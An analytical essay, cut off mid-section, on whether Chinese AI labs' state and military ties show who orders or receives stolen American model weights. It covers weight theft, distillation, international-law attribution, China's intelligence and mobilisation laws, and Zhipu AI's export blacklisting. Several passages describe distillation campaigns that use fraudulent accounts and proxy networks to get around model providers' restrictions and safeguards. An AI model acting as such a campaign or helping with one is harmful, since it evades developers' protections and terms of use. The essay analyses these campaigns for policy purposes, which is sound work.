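# State and military ties of Chinese AI labs as evidence about who receives stolen models

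## Who takes a model, who receives it, and what makes it state espionage

Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) companies have many links with the Chinese state and with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). State funds hold shares in some of them, military bodies use models from some, and Chinese law places duties on all of them. Here, a tie means any such link through ownership, funding, contracts, legal duties or personnel. US officials and legislators often infer state theft from ties. If a model stolen from an American company turned up at a Chinese lab with state ties, they would conclude that the Chinese state had stolen it. That may be right in a given case, but the inference treats several questions as one, and a tie is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

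State espionage is covert theft that a government carries out, directs or controls, though some Americans also use the term for any theft meant to benefit a government. Commercial espionage is covert theft meant to give a company a business advantage, whoever carries it out. One act can be both, as when an intelligence service steals a design and gives it to a manufacturer.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, attributes the conduct of companies to the state. The chairmen wrote that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. The next sentence says that Beijing "is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The committees argue that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", and they devote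 an annex to state support for them. But state support does not show that Beijing ordered the collection. On this account, the developers also took a large number of model outputs, which is different from taking a model.

### An imagined theft

Suppose a hacking company in a provincial Chinese city breaks into an American AI developer's storage and copies the file containing the developer's best model. Four months later, a lab in Beijing is running that model on its own servers. The lab builds a coding assistant on it and sells the assistant to a bank and a PLA research institute.

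The hacking company took the model, and the lab is the recipient, meaning the organisation that ends up holding and using a stolen model. The bank and the institute also use it, but they hold no copy and depend on the lab for access. The story so far does not establish who ordered the theft. The lab may have hired the hackers. A provincial bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, may have commissioned the theft and passed the file on. Or the hackers may have acted on their own and looked for a buyer afterwards.

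Evidence about China's hacking industry makes the last possibility more plausible. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) describes private contractors that compete for government customers. Leaked files from one of them, i-Soon, show that it worked with dozens of state security and police bureaus, and the provincial bureaus often act semi-independently of the central government. Contractors also build networks of hijacked home routers that let hackers hide where their attacks come from, and several groups may use the same network. One specialist told Uren that market forces, rather than a mandate from the ministries, had probably led the move to these networks. So investigators who traced the imagined break-in to a contractor with government customers would know who took the file, but not yet whether one of those customers had asked for it.

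Each role also leaves different evidence. Network logs and malware point to the taker, while payments, contracts and messages point to whoever gave the order. The recipient might be exposed if its model behaved suspiciously like the American one, and purchase notices can identify users. A state fund's shareholding in the Beijing lab is a fact only about the recipient. It has no direct bearing on who broke in, and connecting it to whoever gave the order requires a further inference.

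A prosecutor or diplomat needs to know whether the state ordered the theft, but a defence planner may care mainly about whether the PLA has the model now or could get it from the lab on request. Evidence that the state could obtain a stolen model is much easier to find than evidence that it ordered the theft or received the model.

### Weights and distillation

The file in the story holds the model's weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and together they determine how it processes a question and what it generates in reply. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), training the most powerful models takes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars. A thief with the weights gets many of the resulting abilities without that expense, and can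 run the model without the safeguards that its developer applies to the commercial version. Running it requires suitable chips, but far fewer than training it did. The thief can make as many copies as he likes, and the owner may not notice the loss because the original stays where it was. There is little room for dispute that this is the secret copying of a confidential file.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a large set of questions to a stronger model through its ordinary interface, saves the answers and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that this takes millions of queries against a leading American model. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights. Its own model has different weights and picks up some of the stronger model's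 abilities.

Whether that is theft is disputed. Distillation is common practice, as The Straits Times' *China stealing US AI technology, accuses White House official* notes, and companies often use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It also doesn't require a break-in, since the American company's servers send each answer to an account holder who asked for it. US officials object to the scale and the deceit. WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft of trade* reports their allegation that Chinese firms used a grey market of proxies to get around American companies' geographic restrictions, safeguards and terms of use. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the American talk of distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions only for covert,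 industrial-scale distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation is not theft.

Distillation and weight theft also differ in who fills the four roles. A lab that distils a model does the taking itself, perhaps through a broker, and keeps the result, so taker and recipient are normally the same company. Stolen weights can pass through several parties before anyone runs them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, adds that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights from insiders and hackers, and that distillation circumvents those defences. A Chinese lab's record of distilling is therefore fair evidence that it wants American capabilities and will break an American company's rules to get them, but poor evidence about who would receive stolen weights.

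Most Chinese labs publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and anyone can download them. If a lab distilled an American model and published the result, the PLA could download it the same day, so a tie between the lab and the military would not explain how the military got it.

### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, no Chinese lab is publicly known to have received the stolen weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

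Three accounts come close to showing that a Chinese lab received stolen model weights, but none establishes it. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing more than 1,000 files while he secretly worked for two Chinese companies, but according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, the files concerned Google's chips and the software that runs its supercomputers. In September 2026 Google's threat analysts listed model weights among the targets of hackers with a range of motives, but did not tie any stolen weights to a Chinese lab. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, from which he resigned in September. He told a podcast that he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He published no proof, and even if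 he is right, it remains unknown whether the spies have taken any weights or where they sent them.

States do seem to have an opportunity to steal models. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three on a five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. According to ProtoThema, a company at that level can withstand conventional cyberattacks but remains vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. The report relies on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic said that defence against state-backed attackers needed more investment.

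A theft may also have occurred and stayed secret. The victim may not know or may prefer not to say, and governments keep some information secret; the House committees attached a classified annex to their November report. The absence of a publicly known theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. It does mean that anyone who says where stolen weights go is extrapolating from other thefts and from the ties of the likely recipients.

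Those likely recipients are a fairly small group. In September 2026, US agencies accused the first six companies below of copying American models, as The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) reported. The other three are technology giants with large AI businesses.

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones.
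- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, whose Qwen models have users among developers all over the world, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai company known for chatbots and video generation.
- StepFun, another Shanghai start-up, which builds general-purpose models.
- Zhipu AI, also called Z.AI, a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University and a place on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that it usually refuses.
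- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, whose chatbot has about 380 million monthly users.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat.
- Baidu, the search company, which used to keep its models closed and has since begun to release weights.

### Three tests for calling a theft the state's

In international law, the test is direction and control. In August 2001 the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of jurists, adopted articles on when a state is responsible for someone's conduct. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts rely on them. The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001) reproduces them in full. Four of the articles bear on the imagined theft.

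Under article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, so hacking by officers of the Ministry of State Security would be an act of the state. Article 5 extends the rule to bodies that are not organs but hold some governmental authority by law, provided that they are acting in that capacity at the time. For example, a railway company with police powers acts for the state when its guards arrest a passenger, but not when it sells a ticket. An AI lab that trains or runs a model is not exercising governmental authority either, even if the state owns it.

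Article 8 matters most for hackers and companies. A private person's conduct counts as the state's if that person is "in fact acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state, and the instructions, direction or control must relate to the particular act. The International Court of Justice took this approach in 1986 in a case about the contras, the rebels whom the United States financed against the government of Nicaragua. The court held the United States responsible for its own support but not, in general, for what the contras did, because heavy subsidy and dependence did not prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in question. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal later accepted a looser standard for armed groups, overall control, but even that required the state to take part in planning and supervision, beyond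 financing and equipping the group. State ownership of a company is not enough by itself either. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized an American firm's property, the tribunal that hears claims between the two countries declined to attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that the state had used its shareholding to direct it. In other cases, tribunals did attribute a company's conduct to the state because claimants showed that the state had used its control of the company to bring about a particular result.

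Article 11 works after the fact. Conduct that was private when it happened becomes the state's if the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". The standard example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, which Iran's leaders publicly endorsed and chose to prolong. Merely benefiting would seem to fall short of this. A ministry that quietly ran the stolen model while its spokesman denied all knowledge would be a recipient, and would hardly have acknowledged anything. (Attribution is in any case only half of the legal question. Article 2 also requires that the act breach an international obligation, and lawyers disagree about whether peacetime spying does.)

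Under the US Economic Espionage Act, someone who steals a trade secret commits the crime of economic espionage if he intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents, even if no official asked him to steal it.

The remaining test, purpose, comes from a political pledge. On 25 September 2015 President Barack Obama announced a common understanding with President Xi Jinping of China that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by cyber means (Obama administration, 2015). According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the pledge covers only theft carried out with the intent of giving a competitive advantage. SBS's *US, China vow not to engage in economic cyberespionage* reports that both leaders ended the pledge with the words "for commercial advantage". Obama also said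 that the United States does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain, but his denial did not cover spying for military or diplomatic ends, which both countries do. The pledge therefore excludes theft by a government for its army, as well as theft by a company that no government knowingly supports.

Four versions of the imagined theft come out differently on the three tests.

| Version of the theft | Did the state direct it? | Did the thief mean to benefit a government? | Did it break the 2015 pledge? |
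|---|---|---|---|
| A state security bureau orders the break-in and gives the file to a lab so that it can undersell American rivals | Yes | Yes, since the bureau gets what it ordered | Yes |
| The bureau orders the break-in and gives the file to a PLA institute for weapons research | Yes | Yes | No, the purpose is military |
| The lab pays the hackers in order to save the cost of training, and no official knows | No | No | No |
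| An employee of the American developer copies the file unasked, meaning to give it to a state institute in China | No | Yes | No, no government took part |

The weapons research surely worries Washington most, but it does not break the pledge. The employee who acts unasked could be charged with economic espionage in an American court, even though China would bear no responsibility under article 8. Anyone who says a theft was "the state's" should say which of these things they mean, because a tie that supports one may not support another. Even if a state fund were the largest shareholder of the lab that paid for the hack in the third version, the answers in its row would stay the same.

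### How much a tie can prove

A state or military tie is evidence that the state directed a theft only to the extent that such ties are more common in thefts the state directed than in thefts it did not. The numbers that follow are all invented to illustrate this.

Suppose that 1,000 thefts ended at Chinese labs and that the state directed 200 of them. An investigator who knows nothing else about a case should put the chance that the state directed it at 20%. Now suppose that the lab has a state fund among its shareholders in 90% of the state-directed cases and 75% of the others. That makes 180 directed cases with a fund and 600 undirected ones, so the state directed about 23% of the 780 thefts with this tie. Finding the tie raises the estimate by three points, even though 90% of state-directed cases have it.

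Suppose instead that investigators find a rarer tie, such as a contract under which the lab analyses material from a state security bureau, and that it appears in 60% of the directed cases and 10% of the others. Now 120 directed cases and 80 undirected ones have the tie, so the estimate rises from 20% to 60%. The contract is much better evidence than the shareholding, even though it is missing from many more of the state-directed cases.

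The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (frequency of the tie in directed cases ÷ frequency in other cases)

A chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The shareholding multiplies the odds by 90/75, or 1.2, and the contract multiplies them by 60/10, or 6. The starting estimate also matters. Someone who already thought it 60% likely that the state was behind the theft would move to about 64% after learning of the shareholding. They might well feel that the shareholding had proved the case, even though they were nearly as confident before.

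Weak ties can add up, but only if they are independent. Five independent ties, each as weak as the shareholding, would raise the estimate from 20% to about 38%. If all five follow from one fact, for instance that a city government courted the company with money, office space and a seat on an advisory board, they count roughly as one tie, and the estimate rises only to about 23%. A long list of state links in an official report can therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks. The absence of a common tie is also evidence. If a lab had no state fund among its shareholders, the estimate would fall to about 9%.

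The true frequencies for stolen weights are unknown because there are no public cases to count. They would also depend on the question. A contract to supply the PLA might barely change the odds that the state ordered a theft but greatly change the odds that the PLA will use whatever the lab has. A tie that every Chinese company shares, such as a duty under national law, is present whether or not the state directed the theft, so it does not change the odds of direction. If such a duty matters, it must be because of what it would let the state obtain after the weights had arrived.

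## The argument that any Chinese company can be made to serve the state

The broadest argument for treating a Chinese lab as an arm of the state does not depend on anything the lab has done. It runs roughly like this:

1. Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services.
2. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government moves civilian technology to the PLA.
3. The Communist Party has organisations inside private companies, through which it can learn what they hold and press their managers to share it.
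4. So the state can have whatever a lab receives.

The premises of this argument are largely true, and the state can probably obtain whatever a lab keeps on servers in China. Many people who accept the argument also conclude that a model stolen for a Chinese lab is stolen for the Chinese state, but that conclusion is much less well supported.

### The National Intelligence Law

The legal premise rests mostly on a short statute from June 2017, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen, acting within the law, to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work" and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the "legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organizations".

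Later articles give the duty some force. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to require support from organisations and citizens. Under article 16, officers with the right papers may enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or retrieve relevant files and materials. Under article 28, anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The law also forbids officers to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets, and companies may report those who do. For a lab with a stolen model, article 16 may matter more than the better-known article 7, because model weights are files that an officer could retrieve with little help from the lab.

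Scholars disagree about how far the law reaches. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, argued that the counterespionage law of 2014 had required citizens and companies to prevent spying against China, whereas the new law required them to help Chinese agencies gather intelligence. Tanner also pointed out that the law defines neither "intelligence" nor obstruction, so a company cannot tell whether declining to help is an offence, and that no article gives anyone a right to refuse. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argues that article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. Jeremy Daum, who writes for the website China Law Translate, doubts that article 7 was meant to make people gather or share information, and notes that the law punishes only obstruction. The law comes closest to defining intelligence in article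 11, which describes information about foreign-backed conduct that endangers China. On that reading, a stolen American model would hardly count as intelligence.

The drafting history supports two readings. A May 2017 draft listed enterprises among those required to assist, but the final text refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner took the deletion as a concession, though he doubted it would help companies much. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national China centre, interprets the deletion as a deliberate choice to cover every kind of organisation.

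The wording of article 7 may matter less in practice than either side supposes. Daum accepts that a Chinese company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services. Carlsson writes that the difficulty of refusing comes from power relations and custom rather than any statute, and that the law therefore made no practical difference to Chinese citizens. If they are right, the argument would be nearly as strong without article 7.

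### Replies from Beijing and Huawei

The main public dispute over the law was about whether Chinese agencies could make Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, spy through networks it had built abroad. According to the Financial Times, Zhang Yesui, China's vice-minister of foreign affairs, said in March 2019 that organisations and citizens were obliged to assist intelligence work but that China asks its companies to obey local law abroad. Huawei commissioned an opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, which concluded that the law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. Huawei also maintained that no government had ever asked it to do intelligence work.

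Critics attacked the opinion and its source. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, an Australian commentary, counters that the duty has no geographic limit. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also the firm's deputy Party secretary. Huawei had promoted a review by the London firm Clifford Chance as independent legal advice, but the review carried a disclaimer that it was not an opinion on how Chinese law applies.

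None of this helps a lab that has a stolen model on a server in Beijing. The lab is inside China under any interpretation, and Zhang concedes that it would have a duty to assist.

Another reply is that every country does the same. Edward Lehman says in *U.S. shall stop accusing China's National Intelligence Law*, an article from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, that article 7 is no different from American law. American law does compel companies to hand over information. But Tanner notes that companies have often challenged such demands in federal court, whereas the Chinese law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand.

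### Other laws, and mobilisation for war

Other Chinese statutes require companies to cooperate, some of them under narrower conditions. Article 41 of the counterespionage law (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2023) requires telecoms, internet and delivery companies to assist state security officers, but only when the officers are investigating espionage. A draft of the Data Security Law required the security services to go through strict approval procedures before consulting a company's data, and the final 2021 version kept this requirement. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* described it as a possible step towards limiting the intelligence law. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) took a broad view of these laws, warning that they may compel Chinese employees of American companies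 in China to assist Beijing's intelligence efforts.

The provisions most relevant to a stolen model date from August 2026, when the legislature revised the National Defence Mobilisation Law, which governs how China would turn its economic and social strength into military strength in a crisis. 党建网, a website that the Party's propaganda department runs, published the text in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). Companies that take on military research or production tasks must stock the technology, data and software they need. Once the state has ordered mobilisation, any company that supplies them with technology, data or software must put their needs first. Kwiatkowski's *China’s New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia* adds that the revision provides for expropriation, in which the state keeps what it takes, as well as temporary requisition. The difference hardly matters for model weights,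 because the state could copy them before giving them back.

A lab that supplied AI to weapons makers would fall under these rules much more clearly than under the intelligence law. But companies have to put military needs first only under a mobilisation order, which normally requires the legislature's standing committee to decide that there is a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or development interests. Kwiatkowski thinks "development interests" is vague enough to cover foreign sanctions or export controls. In peacetime, companies only have to carry out preparations and answer truthfully if officials survey their mobilisation potential.

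### Party organisations in private companies

The Party's constitution requires an organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, and the Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions it needs. By the Party's own count, 73% of private companies had such an organisation at the end of 2017. The Party committee of a state-owned company decides major business questions, but in a private company the organisation's formal role is to promote Party policy, see that the company obeys the law and lead the trade union. The Party secretary of a private lab therefore has no formal power to order its engineers to copy a file.

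Informal influence may count for more, especially where the Party secretary is also a senior manager, as the deputy secretary was at Zhong Lun. A Party organisation could also tell officials that a lab has something worth asking for. That would fill a gap in the legal argument, because article 7 does not plainly oblige a company to volunteer anything. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, and foreign politicians have complained that Huawei gives few details about what its Party committee does. State shareholdings can give officials more formal influence, and they vary from lab to lab, whereas Party organisations are so common that having one is little evidence about any particular company.

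### Military-civil fusion in practice

Military-civil fusion is the policy of sharing technology, people and suppliers between civilian industry and the military. President Xi set up a central commission to run it, with himself as chair. According to CNAS (2020), the commission's goal is to promote technology with both civilian and military uses and to bring existing civilian technology into the PLA's arsenal. Much of this relies on private companies choosing to take part when officials open defence research and procurement to them. Even the revised mobilisation law refers to using market mechanisms and encouraging companies to join in military research and production.

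Washington came to see military-civil fusion as something more automatic. During the first Trump administration, the vice president, the secretary of state and other senior officials used it to justify a broad range of policies, according to CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, who wrote the report, described the administration's messaging as often hyperbolic in Defense One (2021) and gave the attempt to ban TikTok as an example. Officials had called the app an active participant in fusion but had little evidence that it had harmed national security. Kania and Laskai also pointed out that fusion continued decades of earlier efforts to draw private companies into defence work, which had limited success at best, according to CNAS (2021).

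They thought the danger was real, and wrote that Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly transferred it to the military. Two years later, in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a commission that advises Congress that the policy was an important part of Beijing's strategy and might matter especially in new fields such as AI.

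More recent evidence supports her on AI. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025) summarises the view of two of them, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul, that China is rapidly integrating civilian innovation into its military capabilities. The PLA would have less reason to award contracts if it could get any company's products on request. The contracts do not prove that the PLA cannot compel companies, but they suggest that it does not usually do so. Unlike the national policy, contracts also differ between companies, so they can be used to tell labs apart.

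### From distillation to the PLA

In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, applied the general argument to AI models in testimony to the House Select Committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). He argues that China lacks the capital, talent and chips to overtake the United States by 2030 through fair competition, so Chinese companies extract American capabilities, often with the Party's support. He says that what they take feeds the economy and "Beijing's military apparatus", and he calls this a "state-backed campaign". His evidence on distillation consists mostly of disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic and earlier findings by the same committee. It identifies companies, but he names no official or agency that told them to do it.

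Mahmood also warns that Beijing, which already subsidises up to half the electricity costs of some large data centres, might eventually pool the country's computing power and nationalise the industry. He expects this would tie AI development more closely to the government and speed up military adoption. His warning makes most sense if the labs are still partly separate from the state, because nationalising them would change much less if the state already had everything they have.

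*The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an essay published by Just Security in June, sets out the inference more fully. Three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. CSET's contract study and dozens of PLA contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models indicate that commercial AI reaches the PLA through military-civil fusion. Distillation can also remove the original developer's safeguards. The essay concludes that extracted capabilities can reach Chinese military and intelligence systems, where they could support cyber operations, influence campaigns and mass surveillance. It recommends that Washington blacklist the three labs and impose full sanctions if they do not change their conduct.

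The essay describes the labs as commercial, and its case does not require that Beijing ordered anything, but it does require that the extracted capabilities reach the military. The middle of the essay says that these capabilities *can* flow to the military, and the conclusion says that they "will likely flow" there, but the long discussion of sanctions in between adds no evidence of transfers. The specific evidence of military use concerns DeepSeek, while the case against Moonshot and MiniMax relies on the general policy of military-civil fusion. The essay also acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model, so even a PLA contract for a DeepSeek model does not show how much American capability the PLA acquired.

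### Reachable, received, ordered

A government's legal power to obtain something from a company can easily be mistaken for evidence that the company has handed it over. For example, in 2012 the US House intelligence committee examined Huawei and its competitor ZTE and found that Chinese law would apparently oblige both companies to cooperate if the government asked to use their systems for malicious purposes. The committee did not find that a security breach had occurred.

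Suppose that a lab obtains stolen weights without official involvement. Before the state has them, officials must learn that the lab has the model, decide that they want it, ask for it, and get a working copy. If each step were 80% likely once the one before it had happened, the chance that the state ended up with the model would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The 80% figure is invented, and it may be too low for a leading American model, which officials would surely want and a lab might offer them in exchange for protection. Copying the file is also far easier than learning to manufacture a jet engine from stolen drawings. A defence planner could reasonably prepare for the PLA to have the model without finding that the transfer took place.

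The argument is even weaker evidence of who ordered the theft. Because the duty to assist would let officials collect a stolen model from any company that had acquired it, the government would have less need to commission the theft. A general power over companies also does not meet the international-law test, which requires control over the particular act.

The argument applies to every Chinese company, so it does not help distinguish one lab from another. Under American law, the Pentagon must decide company by company which ones are "military-civil fusion contributors". The argument has also been applied to individuals. Mahmood reports that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and says that article 7 leaves them "little choice but to comply" with Beijing's demands. But article 7 covers every Chinese citizen, so it cannot help a security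 officer distinguish a spy from a colleague whom no one has approached.

If the argument is accepted in full, all commercial espionage by Chinese companies counts as state espionage. A lab that secretly paid hackers to save itself the cost of training would have committed state espionage, even if no official knew. China would also have broken its 2015 pledge whenever a Chinese company stole a trade secret online for commercial gain, even if Beijing had restrained its own agencies. Someone could consistently accept all this and say that the distinction between company and state espionage was never real in a one-party state. But there would then be no point in citing a particular lab's investors or contracts as evidence that a theft was the state's, because every theft by a Chinese company would already count as one.

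If a defence contract meant that everything a lab acquired belonged to the army, the same would be true of American labs. The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, and *Guns and butter* notes that Washington too has long promoted the exchange of technology between defence and civilian industry.

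## The export blacklisting of Zhipu AI

Unlike the argument from Chinese law, American blacklists apply to specific companies. Zhipu AI has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 16 January 2025, and officials gave a military reason for listing it.

### One sentence of reasons

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started the list in 1997 to name organisations that might divert American goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. The government later widened it to cover activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

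The rule that listed Zhipu (Federal Register, 2025) added eleven Chinese companies to the Entity List. Ten were Zhipu's parent company, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and nine affiliates in Beijing and four other cities. Officials said all ten advance China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research", contrary to American interests, and gave no other reason. They identified no military customer, project or contract. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release from the day before, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), gives the same reason, also without supporting facts.

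Officials gave more detail about other companies. The eleventh on the list, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, was helping to develop lithography, the technique for printing circuits onto chips, for China's advanced chip factories. Officials expected those factories to make chips for military use. Commerce listed the chip designer Sophgo the same day in a separate rule. According to the govinfo text, officials argued that Sophgo's chips furthered Chinese weapons and surveillance programmes, that the group supplied public security bodies, and that its products might reach Huawei.

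The sentence about Zhipu is much harder to check than the claims about Sophgo. An outsider could try to check those, for example by looking for Sophgo's sales to police bureaus, but many different things would make the Zhipu sentence true. Zhipu might have a contract with the PLA, share researchers with a military university, or simply publish good models that PLA engineers download. "Integration" suggests something beyond basic research, but officials did not specify what Zhipu had integrated its research into. Later accounts tend to make the charge more definite than it was. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO*, for example, reports that US officials had alleged that the company "was working with China's military".

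### The standard and the vote

Officials may list an organisation if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it has been involved in activities contrary to American interests, is involved in them now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. American courts use similar words for the standard a police officer must meet to stop someone briefly in the street, which is lower than the standard for an arrest and far lower than the standard for a conviction. Officials do not have to publish the facts they rely on. They may well have had intelligence about Zhipu that they could not release, so the lack of detail in the notice is not evidence that they had no supporting facts.

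The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to list. Commerce chairs it, and its other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. If four departments vote, three can list a company over the objection of the fourth, and any one of the four can then block its removal. A company's continued presence on the list therefore shows that a majority once voted to add it and, if removal has since come to a vote, that at least one department opposed it.

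Zhipu had no chance to comment on the rule before it took effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these rules from the usual notice and public comment, and officials also relied on a general exemption for military and foreign affairs. A listed company can ask to be removed. While it is listed, anyone who wants to send it goods, software or technology under US export jurisdiction needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

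The list serves several purposes, and organisations are removed from it for different reasons. In the rule that added Zhipu, the committee also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center. The reason was diplomatic, as the committee said their removal would help the United States and India cooperate on energy and critical minerals. It did not retract its earlier concerns, and it kept India's uninspected reactors on the list. Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), described the list as a tool "to shape behavior". By contrast, when BIS (2025) removed a Chinese organisation that November, it said additional information had led officials to conclude that the organisation posed no significant risk.

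### Zhipu's reply and its known ties

Zhipu responded on the Chinese messaging service WeChat that the decision lacked a factual basis. It added that it had all the core technology it needed and expected no significant effect on its business (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). Its reply was general, but so was the accusation, since officials had not alleged a particular contract that Zhipu could rebut.

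Zhipu's links with the state are easier to document than any work for the military. The company grew out of Tsinghua University and has state funds among its shareholders. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) attributes the listing to the company's closeness to the Chinese government, but does not mention a military contract.

Zhipu has since acquired more ties of this kind. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Zhipu bought XCore Sigma, a software company that began at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and built a one-gigawatt computing centre entirely with Chinese chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that it has been working with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's Ascend processors.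 None of this is a sale to the PLA. American export policy also gave Zhipu a strong reason to form these ties, since a company that cannot buy American chips has to find Chinese ones. The ties are therefore partly effects of the January 2025 decision, not independent confirmation of it.

### What the listing cost the company

The blacklisting does not seem to have deterred investors much. A funding round in late 2024 valued Zhipu at just over 20 billion yuan, or about $2.7 billion. A year later, the price of its Hong Kong share offering valued it at $6.7 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI seeks up to 640 million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025), even though it had lost $329 million in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $27.3 million. It sold the shares under the English name Knowledge Atlas Technology. The offering raised about HK$4.35 billion, and Conventus Law, a legal news site,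 described it as the first anywhere by a developer of large AI models. On 21 July 2026 the shares closed at HK$1,219, roughly ten times the offer price.

Its newer name, Z.ai, does not appear among the aliases in the 2025 rule, but rebranding does not take a company off the list.

The listing limited Zhipu's access to some American technologies and suppliers, as eWeek notes, but its separate effect is hard to measure. Washington had restricted exports of Nvidia's AI chips to all of China in late 2022, so Zhipu already couldn't buy the best chips through ordinary channels. The measures that have hurt Zhipu most recently also apply to companies that are not on the list. Its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, was due in November 2026 and is late. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*,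 a person familiar with the matter partly blamed the delay on American companies' improving defences against distillation, and expected new US limits on renting computing power abroad to push the release into 2027.

Those limits took effect on 19 November. They apply to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to any company headquartered in China, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Moonshot AI, which is not on the Entity List, is particularly exposed because it rents most of its computing power and prefers overseas suppliers. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power entirely. The limits may therefore affect an unlisted lab more than they affect Zhipu.

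### DeepSeek, approved but not listed

The committee formally makes every decision about who goes on the list, but a company is added only when Commerce publishes a rule, and Commerce can delay publishing it.

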